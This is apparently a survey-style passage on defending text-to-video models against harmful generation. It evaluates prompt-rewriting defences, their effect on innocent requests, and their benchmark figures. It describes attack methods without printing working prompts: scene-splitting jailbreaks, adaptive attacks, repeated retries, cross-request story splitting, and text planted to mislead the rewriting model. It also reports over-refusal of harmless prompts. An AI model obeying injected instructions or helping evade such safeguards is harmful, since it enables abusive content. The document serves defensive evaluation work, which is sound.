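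Actions may also be harder to remove than nudity, which is visible in a single frame. *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) treats removing motion as a separate problem. Adapting a standard method for erasing image concepts gave only modest and uneven results on motion, so the paper's method instead removes the motion's contribution at each denoising step. This still requires someone to name a harmful motion in advance, so it doesn't cover actions such as picking up a bag, which isn't harmful in itself.

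### When to intervene and when to rewrite

Intervening during generation is useful to an operator who controls the generator and wants to suppress specific content, such as nudity, that may come from the image as well as the text. It should supplement rewriting, since neither ConceptGuard nor SIRUS predicts how events will unfold in the video. Before using it, the operator should measure how often it affects harmless requests and how much it degrades the resulting videos.

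A provider that builds on a closed model can intervene only before and after generation. For requests with pictures, the rewriter should be a multimodal model. TrajShield's approach could carry over naturally, with the picture as the first state of the story and the language model predicting the rest. The rewriter could then change what the man in the café does. If the picture itself is the problem, the provider has to edit it or refuse the request. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

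The closest published test, *VPA-Guard* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026), covers pictures with harmful instructions drawn on them. The defence retrieves similar past attacks, with explanations of how they work, and adds them to the prompt as a warning to the generator. Across Veo 3.1, Kling 2.6, Hailuo 2.3 and Wan 2.7, it lowered the average attack success rate from 88.9% to 49.6%, and an average of 12.8% of 45 harmless requests were refused. A provider would still need to check the finished videos, since about half of the attacks succeeded.

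People can also protect their own photos before anyone uploads them. *HARU* (Yajima, Chang and colleagues, 2026) adds to a photo a computed disturbance that interferes with harmful prompts more than with harmless ones. On two image-to-video models, this cut the rate of harmful videos by 30.0 percentage points and lowered the models' success at following harmless instructions by 2.8 points. The method can't protect photos that are already online without the disturbance.

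## Testing whether rewriting keeps what an innocent user asked for

The papers on TrajShield and T2VShield each measure how a defence affects harmless requests, which the attack success rate doesn't cover. Each uses 300 captions from MSVD, a collection of short YouTube clips that people described in a sentence, and scores the resulting videos mainly with two automated measures, CLIP similarity and temporal consistency.

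### What the two scores measure

CLIP similarity is a score for how well a video's frames match a text. It is usually the average cosine between CLIP's vectors for the text and for each frame:

$$\text{CS}(\mathcal{P}, \mathcal{V}) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos\left(\phi(v_t), \psi(\mathcal{P})\right)$$

where $\phi$ encodes a frame and $\psi$ encodes the prompt.

Testing whether the user got what they asked for requires comparing the video with the prompt they typed ($\mathcal{P}$), not the rewritten prompt the generator received ($\mathcal{P}^*$). If a rewriter turns the car park argument into two men sharing a pot of tea, a good video of tea-drinking scores high against $\mathcal{P}^*$, even though the user asked for an argument.

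Liang and colleagues compare the video with the original prompt. Zou and colleagues describe their score only as the consistency between prompt and video, without specifying the original or rewritten prompt, and leave the protocol to a supplement. The two prompts are identical for captions that TrajShield passes unchanged, so the choice affects the score only for captions it altered, where rewriting could have lost something the user asked for.

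Even the right comparison misses a lot. Averaging over frames discards their order, so the café theft gets the same score when played backwards. The comparison may also miss a change of mood. Liang and colleagues describe how T2VShield turned a video of a frightening clown sticking his tongue out into one of a friendly clown waving. Both clips show a clown facing the camera, so the score may change little, even though someone making a horror film would have lost the point of the scene.

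Temporal consistency measures how smoothly one frame follows another. It does not depend on the prompt, so a steady shot of an empty car park would score high whatever the user had asked for. When Liang and colleagues retrained Open-Sora to unlearn harmful videos, its temporal consistency rose from 0.972 to 0.991, the best in their comparison, even though its videos became much less like real ones.

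### Results on everyday captions

The table shows CLIP similarity in the tests by Zou and colleagues. Higher is better.

| Defence | Pixverse 5.5 | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.719 | 0.717 | 0.715 |
| Keyword list | 0.688 | 0.716 | 0.710 |
| Toxic-BERT classifier | 0.714 | 0.702 | 0.709 |
| Free rewriting | 0.701 | 0.698 | 0.704 |
| TrajShield | 0.717 | 0.701 | 0.716 |

TrajShield left the scores on Pixverse and Sora almost unchanged. On Veo it lowered the score by 0.016, to below the keyword list's score and close to that of free rewriting. Zou and colleagues call TrajShield's scores comparable to those without a defence, but they give no error bars.

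The keyword list's results show roughly how far to trust these differences. The list checks only the text, so it should treat the same 300 captions identically whichever generator comes next. But the similarity score fell by 0.031 on Pixverse and by 0.001 on Veo. Something other than the list's decisions must explain most of that gap, perhaps the way the researchers scored blocked prompts. Because unexplained differences can be this large, TrajShield's drop on Veo is weak evidence that it spoils innocent requests, and its results on the other two generators are weak evidence that it doesn't.

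TrajShield changed temporal consistency by at most 0.002. Free rewriting lowered it by about the same amount, 0.02, on all three generators, so that drop is more likely to be a real effect.

T2VShield raised the similarity score on Open-Sora from 0.158 to 0.163 and temporal consistency from 0.972 to 0.989. Liang and colleagues conclude that it preserves quality. But both retraining methods, which made the videos less realistic, raised the similarity score further, to 0.165. The highest score, 0.167, went to a defence that breaks up sensitive words with symbols and so should leave most everyday captions unchanged.

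Open-Sora's score without a defence is also suspiciously low. It is about the same as the 0.157 that CogVideoX scored after unlearning had ruined its videos, whereas CogVideoX scored 0.299 without a defence. Perhaps Open-Sora's videos hardly matched their captions, or perhaps the researchers calculated the score differently. If the videos were that poor, a bad rewrite could not have lowered the score much.

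Scores from the two papers aren't comparable. The CLIP cosine similarity between an image and a matching caption is typically around 0.3, and a common variant multiplies it by 2.5, which would turn 0.29 into about 0.72. This scaling may explain the whole difference between the two papers' scores.

### How often innocent prompts change

Everyday captions are an easy test for TrajShield because it changes a prompt only if some part of the predicted story exceeds the risk threshold. Few captions about cooking or playing the guitar should come near that threshold. When a caption doesn't exceed it, the "defended" video is another clip made from the same prompt, so its score doesn't measure how well the rewriter works.

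T2VShield rewrites every prompt, so the captions test its rewriter, though they seldom contain anything to remove. The rewriter's instructions limit the final version to one sentence, so a user who wrote a paragraph could lose most of the detail. MSVD captions can't reveal this problem because they are already one sentence long. The instructions also list "transformation" as a type of risk alongside violence and hate, so a prompt about a caterpillar becoming a butterfly might count as risky. That type presumably comes from T2VSafetyBench, which has a category for one thing turning into another.

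Neither T2VShield nor TrajShield reports how often its system changed an innocent prompt in a way that mattered. T2VShield also doesn't report how often its rewriter refused one. Counting the captions that exceeded TrajShield's threshold would have been a start. The VALOR paper does report a false positive rate for images.

A low error rate can affect many people, as with false alarms in the output check. If 100 of 10,000 requests are malicious and a defence wrongly alters 5% of the other 9,900, it changes 495 innocent prompts.

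Some of those 495 people will still get roughly what they wanted. If the rewrites kept the original meaning as often as the rewrites for image generation that Cheng and colleagues tested, between 167 and 277 of them would get something they hadn't asked for.

This would barely change an average similarity score. If each altered prompt lost 0.1, the average over all the innocent requests would fall by 0.005, a sixth of the unexplained difference between generators for the keyword list.

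The overall error rate can also hide which users the errors affect. Suppose 500 of the 9,900 innocent requests involve violence or injury for a legitimate reason, and the defence alters 80% of those but only 1% of the others. It alters 494 prompts, almost the same total as before, but 400 of them come from a small group of people who now find it nearly impossible to do their work with the service.

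### Matched borderline requests

The hard cases are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A useful test would pair them:

| Setting | Harmless request | Harmful counterpart | What the video must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage fight | Actors rehearse a sword fight in a theatre | Men wound each other with swords | The fight |
| War reporting | A reporter walks past shelled houses | A clip that glorifies killing civilians | The destruction |
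| Medical training | A paramedic dresses a bleeding arm | The same wound, shown only to shock | The wound and its treatment |
| Crime drama | A detective finds a covered body | The murder in graphic detail | The body |

Both systems could easily fail on these. TrajShield usually replaces a physical fight with a verbal standoff, which would keep the theatre and the actors but remove the fight the user asked for. T2VShield has the model state the author's intent before it classifies the risk, which should help it recognise a rehearsal. But its final check rules out explicit violence whatever the intent, and it also rules out "instructions", which is a problem for a first-aid video.

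Cheng and colleagues built their image benchmark from pairs like these. A language model wrote the harmless prompts first, then turned a sample of them into harmful versions. People checked 100 prompts per category and agreed with more than 92% of the model's harmless labels.

Comparing the pairs revealed a fault that an overall refusal rate would hide: some harmless prompts were refused more often than harmful ones. For illegal activities, the image generator FLUX1.1-Pro refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts but only 58.4% of the harmful ones. DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% and 67%, though with 100 prompts of each kind that gap could be chance. In one pair, a video game scene about planning drug-smuggling routes was refused, while the realistic version was accepted.

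For a rewriter, the equivalent figure is the intervention rate, the share of prompts it changes. A builder should measure it on both halves of the pairs and at several thresholds, since a rewriter with a lower threshold will change more prompts in both halves. With 200 harmless prompts in a category, as in the smaller version of Cheng and colleagues' benchmark, a measured rate of 5% has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

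An innocent video prompt can still need intervention. The car park prompt, for example, should be changed if the generator tends to add a fight. Even with images, the harmless prompts led to harmful pictures 5% to 11% of the time, depending on the generator. A video test should therefore begin by making several clips from each innocent prompt with no defence. If some clips are harmful, changing the prompt was justified, and the test should then check whether the new version kept what the user wanted. If none are harmful, the change was probably unnecessary.

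The labels also depend on what the service allows. Providers may differ, for example, on whether to accept a news report that shows bodies. Cheng and colleagues adapted their benchmark to a strict copyright policy, which allowed only works by dead authors, by changing the instructions to the model that wrote the prompts. The model then wrote prompts about *Hamlet* and Mozart. A video provider could do the same with its own written policy.

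### Asking people whether the video met the request

Counting interventions or refusals isn't enough to show whether rewriting keeps what the user asked for. After Cheng and colleagues' rewriter reworded the harmless prompts about illegal activities, Google's Imagen 3 refused 2% of them instead of 48%. But fewer than half of the new prompts meant the same as the old ones, and people had to read the prompts to find this out.

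Dai, Chen and colleagues, in *SafeSora*, offer a good model for collecting such judgements on video. Their dataset, presented at NeurIPS in 2024, contains 51,691 comparisons between two videos made for the same prompt. Paid annotators first compared the videos on four points:

- how well each followed the instructions
- whether shapes and movements were correct
- how much each video conveyed
- how good each looked

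They then chose the more helpful video overall. In a separate task, they marked any of 12 kinds of harm and chose the safer video. They judged each video together with the user's own prompt, even if a language model had expanded that prompt before generation, and a test of rewriting needs the same comparison.

Safety and helpfulness need separate ratings, since a video can be safe only because it is useless. VideoCrafter1, an early open model, produced fewer harmful videos than its successor, mainly because it was worse at following prompts. A combined rating could reward that weakness. Of the four points, following instructions correlated most strongly with overall helpfulness (0.85).

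On potentially harmful prompts, the video chosen as more helpful differed from the one chosen as safer 53.39% of the time. Choosing at random would produce a mismatch 50% of the time, so the figure suggests that the two ratings were nearly unrelated, although Dai and colleagues present it as a conflict between the two aims. Either way, a safety score can't stand in for a helpfulness score.

To test a rewriter this way, a builder could show people the original prompt with two clips in random order, one made with the defence and one without it, and ask which is more helpful. For innocent prompts whose undefended clips are all safe, the defended clip should win about half the comparisons. If it wins only 40%, the defence is making the videos less helpful. The raters should also say whether each video met the request at all, because they can prefer one video even when both fail.

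This takes more effort than running CLIP, but automated judges may not be a good substitute. GPT-4o agreed well with people about which kinds of harm a video contained, but poorly about which of two videos was better. Its agreement on preferences moved closer to chance as the researchers gave it more frames. Dai and colleagues also trained a model to predict which video people would find more helpful, and it matched people's choices 65.29% of the time. Newer multimodal models may well do better, but a builder should check them against human judgments first. In the TrajShield and T2VShield papers, human raters judged harm but not whether innocent users got what they asked for.

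### Checking the rewritten prompt piece by piece

Systems that rewrite prompts to improve video quality have the same problem, because they can add detail and lose the user's meaning along the way. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SCMAPR*, built a rewriter that checks for this before generating anything. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits the user's prompt into elements, sorted into characters, objects, actions, locations and scenery.
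2. The system divides the rewritten prompt into sentences and finds the one closest in meaning to each element.
3. A language model decides whether that sentence supports the element, omits it or contradicts it.

If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of elements, the coverage is

$$p_{\text{ET}} = \frac{\left|\{a \in \mathcal{A} : a \text{ is supported}\}\right|}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

and $p_{\text{CT}}$ is the share that the rewrite contradicts. The system accepts a rewrite only if $p_{\text{ET}} = 1$ and $p_{\text{CT}} = 0$. Otherwise it revises the prompt using the list of failed elements, for up to five rounds. On 946 prompts from VBench, a benchmark of video quality, 86.47% passed after one rewrite and the rest after two or three.

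In one example, the user asked for "a dim glow appearing from nowhere". The first rewrite had a blue glow coming from a crack in an old tree and growing brighter. It kept only the glow from the request, so coverage was 0.25. After two revisions, the light appeared slowly with no visible source, and coverage reached 1.

The final prompt still contained a misty forest and gnarled roots that the user never mentioned, because the check detects losses and contradictions but not additions. That is acceptable for a system meant to add detail, but a safety rewriter should also check that it hasn't added anything harmful.

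The evidence that the check preserves meaning is weak. The average VBench score fell from 88.21% to 87.63% without checking and revision, but the six scores behind that average measure appearance, smoothness and consistency, not whether the video matches the prompt.

The method suits temporally emergent risk well. The car park prompt has three elements: two men, a heated argument and a parking lot. The rewrite in which the men argue across the roof of a car keeps all three, because the user's prompt didn't describe any harm. Anything less than full coverage on prompts like this is therefore a fault in the safety rewriter.

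If the prompt states the harm, the strict rule would make the rewriter put it back. A builder would have to mark which elements to keep and which to remove, then accept a rewrite only if it supports all the elements to keep and none of those to remove. If a model wrongly marked "fight" for removal in the sword fight prompt, the check would accept a rewrite without the fight, so it can't replace the test with people. It could still catch careless rewrites before they reach the generator. Yang and colleagues report that checking took 14.7 seconds per prompt on average, compared with 467 seconds to generate a video on one graphics processor.

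The list of failed elements would also make it easier to tell users what has changed. Neither TrajShield's published algorithm nor T2VShield's includes such a notice, but a service could tell the theatre director that it had left out the fight. The share of users who object would be an easy ongoing measure of how often the rewriter gets innocent requests wrong, although it would miss people who give up without objecting.

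## Testing whether the defence holds against stories split into harmless shots

A defence that leaves innocent requests alone must still stop disguised harmful ones, such as a harmful story split into shots that each look harmless. In *Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) scored such prompts with OpenAI's moderation tool. Violent requests averaged 0.35 as originally written, while their separate scenes averaged 0.04.

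The scenes taken together scored 0.22. Reading the whole prompt at once therefore recovers some of the warning signs, but a filter would still rate the disguised request as milder than the original. A better defence has to infer what the shots mean together. TrajShield should be good at this because it predicts the whole story before scoring it.

### Results on prompts without a disguise

Most of the evidence for TrajShield comes from prompts that state the harm openly. Zou and colleagues took 50 such prompts from each of T2VSafetyBench's 14 categories, 700 in all, and ran them on six generators (Pixverse, Hailuo, Kling, Seedance, Veo and Sora 2) with and without the defence. They left out disguised prompts so that clever wording wouldn't confuse the comparison. The table shows average attack success rates.

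| Group of categories | No defence | TrajShield |
|---|---|---|
| Content safety | 81.3% | 19.3% |
| Legal and rights-related | 53.4% | 17.8% |
| Societal | 81.5% | 19.2% |
| Temporal | 66.6% | 14.3% |
| All 14 categories | 70.2% | 17.8% |

These averages come from the paper's full table of results because its prose misstates several of them. The prose wrongly gives a drop from 75.7% to 17.6% for the temporal categories. It also gives Pixverse's figure of 70.0% as the average over all generators and attributes Sora 2's 90.7% to Kling. The introduction claims a reduction of up to 54.36% "compared to existing prompt-level baselines", but that figure compares TrajShield with no defence on Pixverse. TrajShield's advantage over the best other defence on each generator was still large, at about 16 points on Pixverse, 19 on Veo and 31 on Sora 2.

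With TrajShield, the number of harmful sequential-action videos on Sora 2 fell from 46 in 50 to 7 in 50, far too big a drop to be chance. The remaining rate is much less certain. Its 95% interval runs from about 7% to 26%, so the results for single categories can't show which kinds of harm TrajShield handles best. Even the lower average for the temporal group may be luck. Its 900 videos come from only 150 prompts, each sent to six generators, and a prompt that defeats the rewriter on one generator may well do so on several.

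TrajShield made little difference where few videos were harmful without it. On Kling, the rate for dynamic variation stayed at 20%, and the copyright rate rose by one video on both Kling and Veo. The rates with the defence hardly depended on the rates without it. The generators' averages ranged from 51.4% to 90.7% without TrajShield, but only from 15.6% to 20.9% with it.

One possible reason is that the judge marks some harmless videos as harmful regardless of the defence. If the judge was shown the original prompt, as in T2VSafetyBench's protocol, some of the remaining 17.8% may be false alarms.

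Their test on SafeWatch, a collection of unsafe real videos, suggests that this effect isn't constant. On 50 SafeWatch prompts, between 20% and 48% of videos were harmful without the defence. With it, the rate fell below 6% on every generator and to zero on Veo and Sora 2, though zero failures in 50 still allows a true rate of up to about 7%. A judge that always added about 15 points could not have produced rates this low. It could still overcount harm more on the benchmark's prompts, which were more harmful to start with.

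The rates without the defence are also strangely high. Zou and colleagues report 90.7% for Sora 2 and 70.3% for Veo 3.1. *Between Safe Boundaries* (Peng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also took 50 prompts per category from T2VSafetyBench, but reports 32.7% and 39.2% for the same two generators. Lee and colleagues got 30.5% for Sora 2 on a smaller selection. The teams sampled different prompts, Peng's team used GPT-5 as the judge, and the providers may have changed their filters between tests.

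How much this matters depends on the cause. A stricter judge would raise the rates both with and without TrajShield, so the comparison between them would still hold. But if TrajShield was tested on Sora 2 through a route with weaker filters, it would help less on the ordinary service, because OpenAI's filters would already stop many of the prompts credited to TrajShield.

Three annotators voted on each video, and their figures with TrajShield were 16.2% on Pixverse, 15.7% on Veo and 19.4% on Sora 2. Across all the defences compared, the human figures differed from those of the automated judge, GPT-4o, by at most about 1.5 percentage points, so the improvement is unlikely to be an artefact of the automated judge.

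Similar totals are weaker evidence that GPT-4o and the human annotators agree on individual videos, since two sets of verdicts can have the same total and disagree about which videos are harmful. Zou and colleagues don't report agreement by video or by category. Those figures would be especially useful for the temporal categories, where GPT-4o agreed least with volunteers in T2VSafetyBench's own tests. It's also unclear how many videos the annotators rated. It probably wasn't 700, because 14 of the 15 human percentages don't correspond to a whole number of videos out of 700.

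### Results on disguised prompts

Zou and colleagues also tested prompts from four attack methods. Two were first developed for image generators. The paper groups the other two, SceneSplit and SPARK, as attacks that exploit the temporal structure of video. SceneSplit, which Lee's team developed, splits stories into shots. SPARK's full title refers to "auditory and recontextualized knowledge", which suggests that it relies more on sound and context than on the order of events. SceneSplit is therefore the only clear test of the defence against stories split into harmless shots.

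With no added defence, SceneSplit and SPARK were the most successful attacks on most generators. On Sora 2, SceneSplit succeeded for 93.3% of requests and SPARK for 95.1%. With TrajShield, the success rate fell to between roughly 6% and 21% for every combination of attack and generator. SPARK, for example, succeeded for 12.9% of requests on Seedance and 18.1% on Kling.

The remaining rates are about as low as those for undisguised prompts, which suggests that the language model detects a harmful story about equally well whether the user states or implies it. Zou and colleagues conclude that TrajShield doesn't depend on assumptions about any particular attack.

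That conclusion goes too far, because they don't explain how they ran the attacks. SceneSplit isn't a fixed list of prompts. Lee and colleagues allow it up to 15 attempts per request, and it uses the result of each failed attempt to adjust the next. There are two ways to test a defence against an attack of this kind:

- **Replaying old prompts.** The researchers run the attack on the undefended generator, keep the prompts it ends with, and send those prompts through the defence.
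- **Re-running the attack.** The attack gets all its attempts against the defended system and can adjust to it.

Replaying tests TrajShield only on prompts tuned for a different target, so the attacks must be re-run to show whether it can handle someone who is trying to get past it. The paper never mentions an attack receiving feedback from the defended system, so replaying seems more likely, but re-running can't be ruled out. Four of TrajShield's seven authors also worked on SPARK, so they could presumably have re-run at least that attack without much trouble.

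Replaying can also make a defence look better than it is. A generator makes a different clip each time, so a prompt that an attack selected because it once produced a harmful video often fails on the next try, even without a defence. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* measured this effect for an automated prompt search. With the same filters in place, the search succeeded for 46.7% of targets when scored on the run that selected the prompts, but only 7.5% of the time on fresh runs with a larger set of targets.

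If TrajShield's undefended rates came from the runs used to select the attack prompts, part of the drop would have happened even without the defence. To control for this, the researchers could send the final prompts to the undefended generator again and compare TrajShield's rate with the result. This problem doesn't affect the drop from 70.2% to 17.8% on undisguised prompts, because nobody selected those prompts for having worked before.

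### Comparison with other defences

TrajShield outperforms the keyword list, the Toxic-BERT classifier and free rewriting by a wide margin, but that comparison used only undisguised prompts on three of the six generators. Zou and colleagues give no baseline results for SceneSplit or the other attacks.

This leaves out the comparison in which predicting a story should matter most. A keyword list will do badly on shots that contain no harmful words. It is harder to guess how well free rewriting would do, because a capable language model that reads all the shots may recognise the story without any special procedure. In that case, most of TrajShield's advantage on split stories would disappear. If the model misses the story, the result would be the best available argument for predicting it explicitly.

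T2VShield is missing from the comparison too. Zou and colleagues describe it as the only comprehensive defence for text-to-video models before theirs. They argue that it overlooks harm that emerges over time, but they don't test this. T2VShield's own results come from different generators and prompts, so the published figures don't show which system is safer.

### Which parts of TrajShield do the work

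Zou and colleagues ran versions of TrajShield on Kling with one of the three stages missing. Removing the rewriter did the most damage, as described earlier. The effects of removing the other stages are easiest to see for disturbing content:

| System | Harmful videos, disturbing content |
|---|---|
| No defence | 74% |
| TrajShield without the story prediction and risk scores | 70% |
| TrajShield without splitting the prompt into scene, story and goal | 48% |
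| Full TrajShield | 18% |

The split is only a preparatory step, but removing it raised the rate for misinformation from 28% to 48%, close to the 50% that Kling produced with no defence. The rate for political sensitivity rose from 24% to 44%. Both categories depend heavily on the user's goal, so stating that goal may help the language model detect the problem, although the goal statement is meant to keep the rewrite faithful.

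The stage that predicts the story also writes the instruction that tells the rewriter what to remove, so a version without that stage loses both. The 70% therefore doesn't establish that prediction itself is essential. The categories where the rate rose suggest that the instruction matters at least as much. The rate rose from 20% to 60% for gore, from 20% to 42% for illegal activities, and from 14% to 38% for borderline pornography. A prompt for gore usually mentions the gore, so a system shouldn't have to predict a story to find it.

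The ablations so far show that TrajShield needs all three stages as built, but they don't show that it needs to reason about time. A version that scored the prompt as a single piece of text, then wrote the same kind of instruction, would separate the effect of that reasoning from the effect of the instruction. Testing this version on split stories as well as plain prompts would show whether predicting the beginning, middle and end justifies the extra complexity.

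The choice of language model made little difference to the average attack success rate. The next table gives the rates on Kling for TrajShield with five language models. The first column of figures is the mean over all 14 categories.

| Language model | All categories | Gore | Disturbing content | Misinformation | Sequential action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.4% | 38% | 32% | 20% | 6% |
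| DeepSeek-V3 (default) | 17.6% | 20% | 18% | 28% | 12% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 18.6% | 42% | 30% | 18% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.4% | 30% | 38% | 30% | 8% |
| Kimi K2 | 19.9% | 16% | 28% | 22% | 18% |

The differences between the averages are small enough to be chance. There is also some reason to doubt GPT-4o's small lead, because GPT-4o was the default judge and its judgments might be lenient on scenes that it would itself classify as safe.

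The models differ more within individual categories. With Grok 4 Fast, 21 of 50 gore prompts still led to harmful videos, compared with 8 for Kimi K2. Grok 4 Fast did best on sequential action, where Kimi K2 did worst. The gap on gore is hard to attribute entirely to chance, although a few large gaps will occur by chance across five models and 14 categories. A builder who cares most about graphic violence should test several models on that category and ignore the overall average. Newer models may predict stories better than any of these five, and swapping one in requires a new risk threshold but no training.

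### What repeated attempts do to the success rate

With TrajShield, 17.8% of attempts still produce a harmful video, and someone who fails can try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is $1 - 0.822^5$, or about 62%. Without the defence, 70.2% of single attempts succeed, and the chance of at least one success in five is 99.8%. TrajShield still helps against repeated attempts, but much less than against a single one.

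Assuming that attempts are independent is pessimistic for the defender. At the other extreme, the same 17.8% of prompts might always get through and the rest never, so retrying would achieve nothing. The truth is probably in between. In *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, at least one of four attempts at a sequential-action prompt succeeded 32.7% of the time, whereas independent attempts at the single-attempt rate of 12.5% would have given 41.4%. Some prompts were therefore consistently harder than others, but retrying still raised the success rate.

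If success against TrajShield varies between prompts as much as it did in that experiment, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 49% of the time, based on a beta distribution fitted to the two measured rates. The experiment had no rewriter, so 49% is only a rough guide, but it is probably closer to the true rate than either 17.8% or 62%.

Rewriting adds some randomness, so a language model given the same prompt twice may write a careful alternative once and a careless one the next time. A service could store each rewrite and reuse it when the same prompt comes back, but this works only if the user doesn't change the wording. Scoring the rewritten story before generating the video would help more, since it could catch a careless rewrite however the user worded the prompt.

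Limiting retries is harder for TrajShield than for a system that refuses, because TrajShield always returns a video and so never blocks a persistent user. The provider could instead count how often an account's prompts exceed the risk threshold and start refusing after several similar ones in a row. The limit would have to be high enough for someone making a crime drama, whose prompts will repeatedly exceed the threshold for good reasons.

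### Attacks adjusted to the defence

The retry calculation assumes that the attacker learns nothing from a failure, but an adaptive attack uses the defence's responses to adjust to it. Zou and colleagues don't describe any of their tests as adaptive, and they ran one only if they re-ran SceneSplit or SPARK against the defended system.

TrajShield may be more exposed to such attacks than a filter, because an attacker can see from a rewritten video what the rewriter changed and kept, but learns from a refusal only that the prompt failed. Attackers would learn even more from the notices recommended earlier, which would explain how the service had altered a prompt. The notices are probably still worth having, since they help many honest users and the video already reveals much of the same information. But a service shouldn't show the risk scores or the state that triggered the rewrite, because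 these would help an attacker far more than a film-maker.

The closest published evidence concerns a check of the finished video. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* describes an experimental check that reads the frames in order, and an attack adjusted to evade it. The check scored a harmful clip above a shuffled one 74% of the time before the adjustment and 52% afterwards, which is barely better than guessing. Adding a frame-by-frame check held the attacker's success rate to about 30%, because the clips that evaded the first check tended to show harm in single frames.

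A rewriter might be easier or harder to fool than that check. The result still suggests that relying on one automated judgment is risky, and TrajShield uses one language model to produce the story, the scores and the new prompt. The result also supports adding an output check that works differently from the rewriter, so that a prompt adjusted to get past one is likely to be stopped by the other.

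None of three later studies from 2026 tested TrajShield. Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCA*, tested a rewriting defence, T2VShield, and 29.7% of a fixed set of jailbreak prompts succeeded against it. Peng and colleagues and *The Temporal Moderation Gap* tested only checks that block rather than rewrite.

An adaptive test with 50 requests and up to 15 attempts at each would take at most 750 videos, plus a few hundred to score the final prompts on fresh runs. The main comparison needed 4,200 videos for the undefended half alone. The attacker should know how TrajShield works, since the method is public, and should see exactly what a user would see. The results should include the success rate after one attempt and after all 15. The test should include harmless prompts at the same threshold, because a rewriter that changes everything could resist attacks very well and still be useless.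 The researchers could publish all these rates without releasing any of the prompts.

### Text aimed at the rewriter

TrajShield gives the user's prompt to a language model, which can treat part of its input as instructions. Someone could therefore include text meant for the rewriter and not for the video generator. Zou and colleagues don't test this, and their published algorithm has no step that guards against it. The same model splits the prompt, scores the story and writes the replacement, so if a false claim about the request misleads it at the start, the error may carry through every later stage.

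Ordinary code can provide some protection by requiring each stage to return its results in a fixed format, checking that every state has its scores, and refusing the request if anything is missing. These checks catch malformed or incomplete output, but not correctly formatted scores that are too low.

A separate model could also check the final prompt without seeing the original, which would make it harder for the user's text to influence the checker. The text could still have some influence, because TrajShield copies the subjects, setting and style word for word into the new prompt, along with any instructions hidden in them. The builder could have the rewriting model restate those fields in its own words, which would lose some fidelity, or accept only plain descriptions in them.

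An output check that uses only the frames avoids the problem almost entirely. Giving it the user's prompt as well, as T2VSafetyBench does with its judge, would reintroduce some of the risk.

### Long videos and separate requests

A prompt with many shots, like a long video, is hard to fit into the three-state summary, and the language model may leave out as unimportant the shot that explains the rest. In the café theft, that could be the shot of the owner putting the bag down. Without it, the summary describes only a man carrying a bag out of a café.

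Zou and colleagues don't measure when three states stop being enough. To find out, a builder could write the same harmful stories with three, six and twelve shots and compare the success rates, keeping the number of states fixed. If the rate rises with the number of shots, the system needs a state for each shot. Running the harmless versions too would show how many false alarms the extra states cause.

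A user can also spread a story over several requests and join the clips afterwards, which TrajShield's tests don't cover. TrajShield checks one prompt at a time, so it would score each clip as a complete story and might well detect no harm in any of them.

The easiest case to handle is a service that lets users extend a video they have already made, because the provider knows what came before. With only a small change to the method, TrajShield could take the earlier clip's story as its opening states and predict onwards from them. The rewriter would alter only the new part, since the existing clip can't change.

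Separate clips from the same account are harder to check. The provider could run the story analysis on a user's recent prompts together, but it wouldn't know which clips the user plans to combine, or in what order. Ten clips can form 90 ordered pairs, and an innocent user's pairs will sometimes look like a crime. The provider might reasonably limit the analysis to prompts that share the same characters and setting. If the user makes the clips on different services, or films some of them with a phone, no single provider has enough information to recognise the story.
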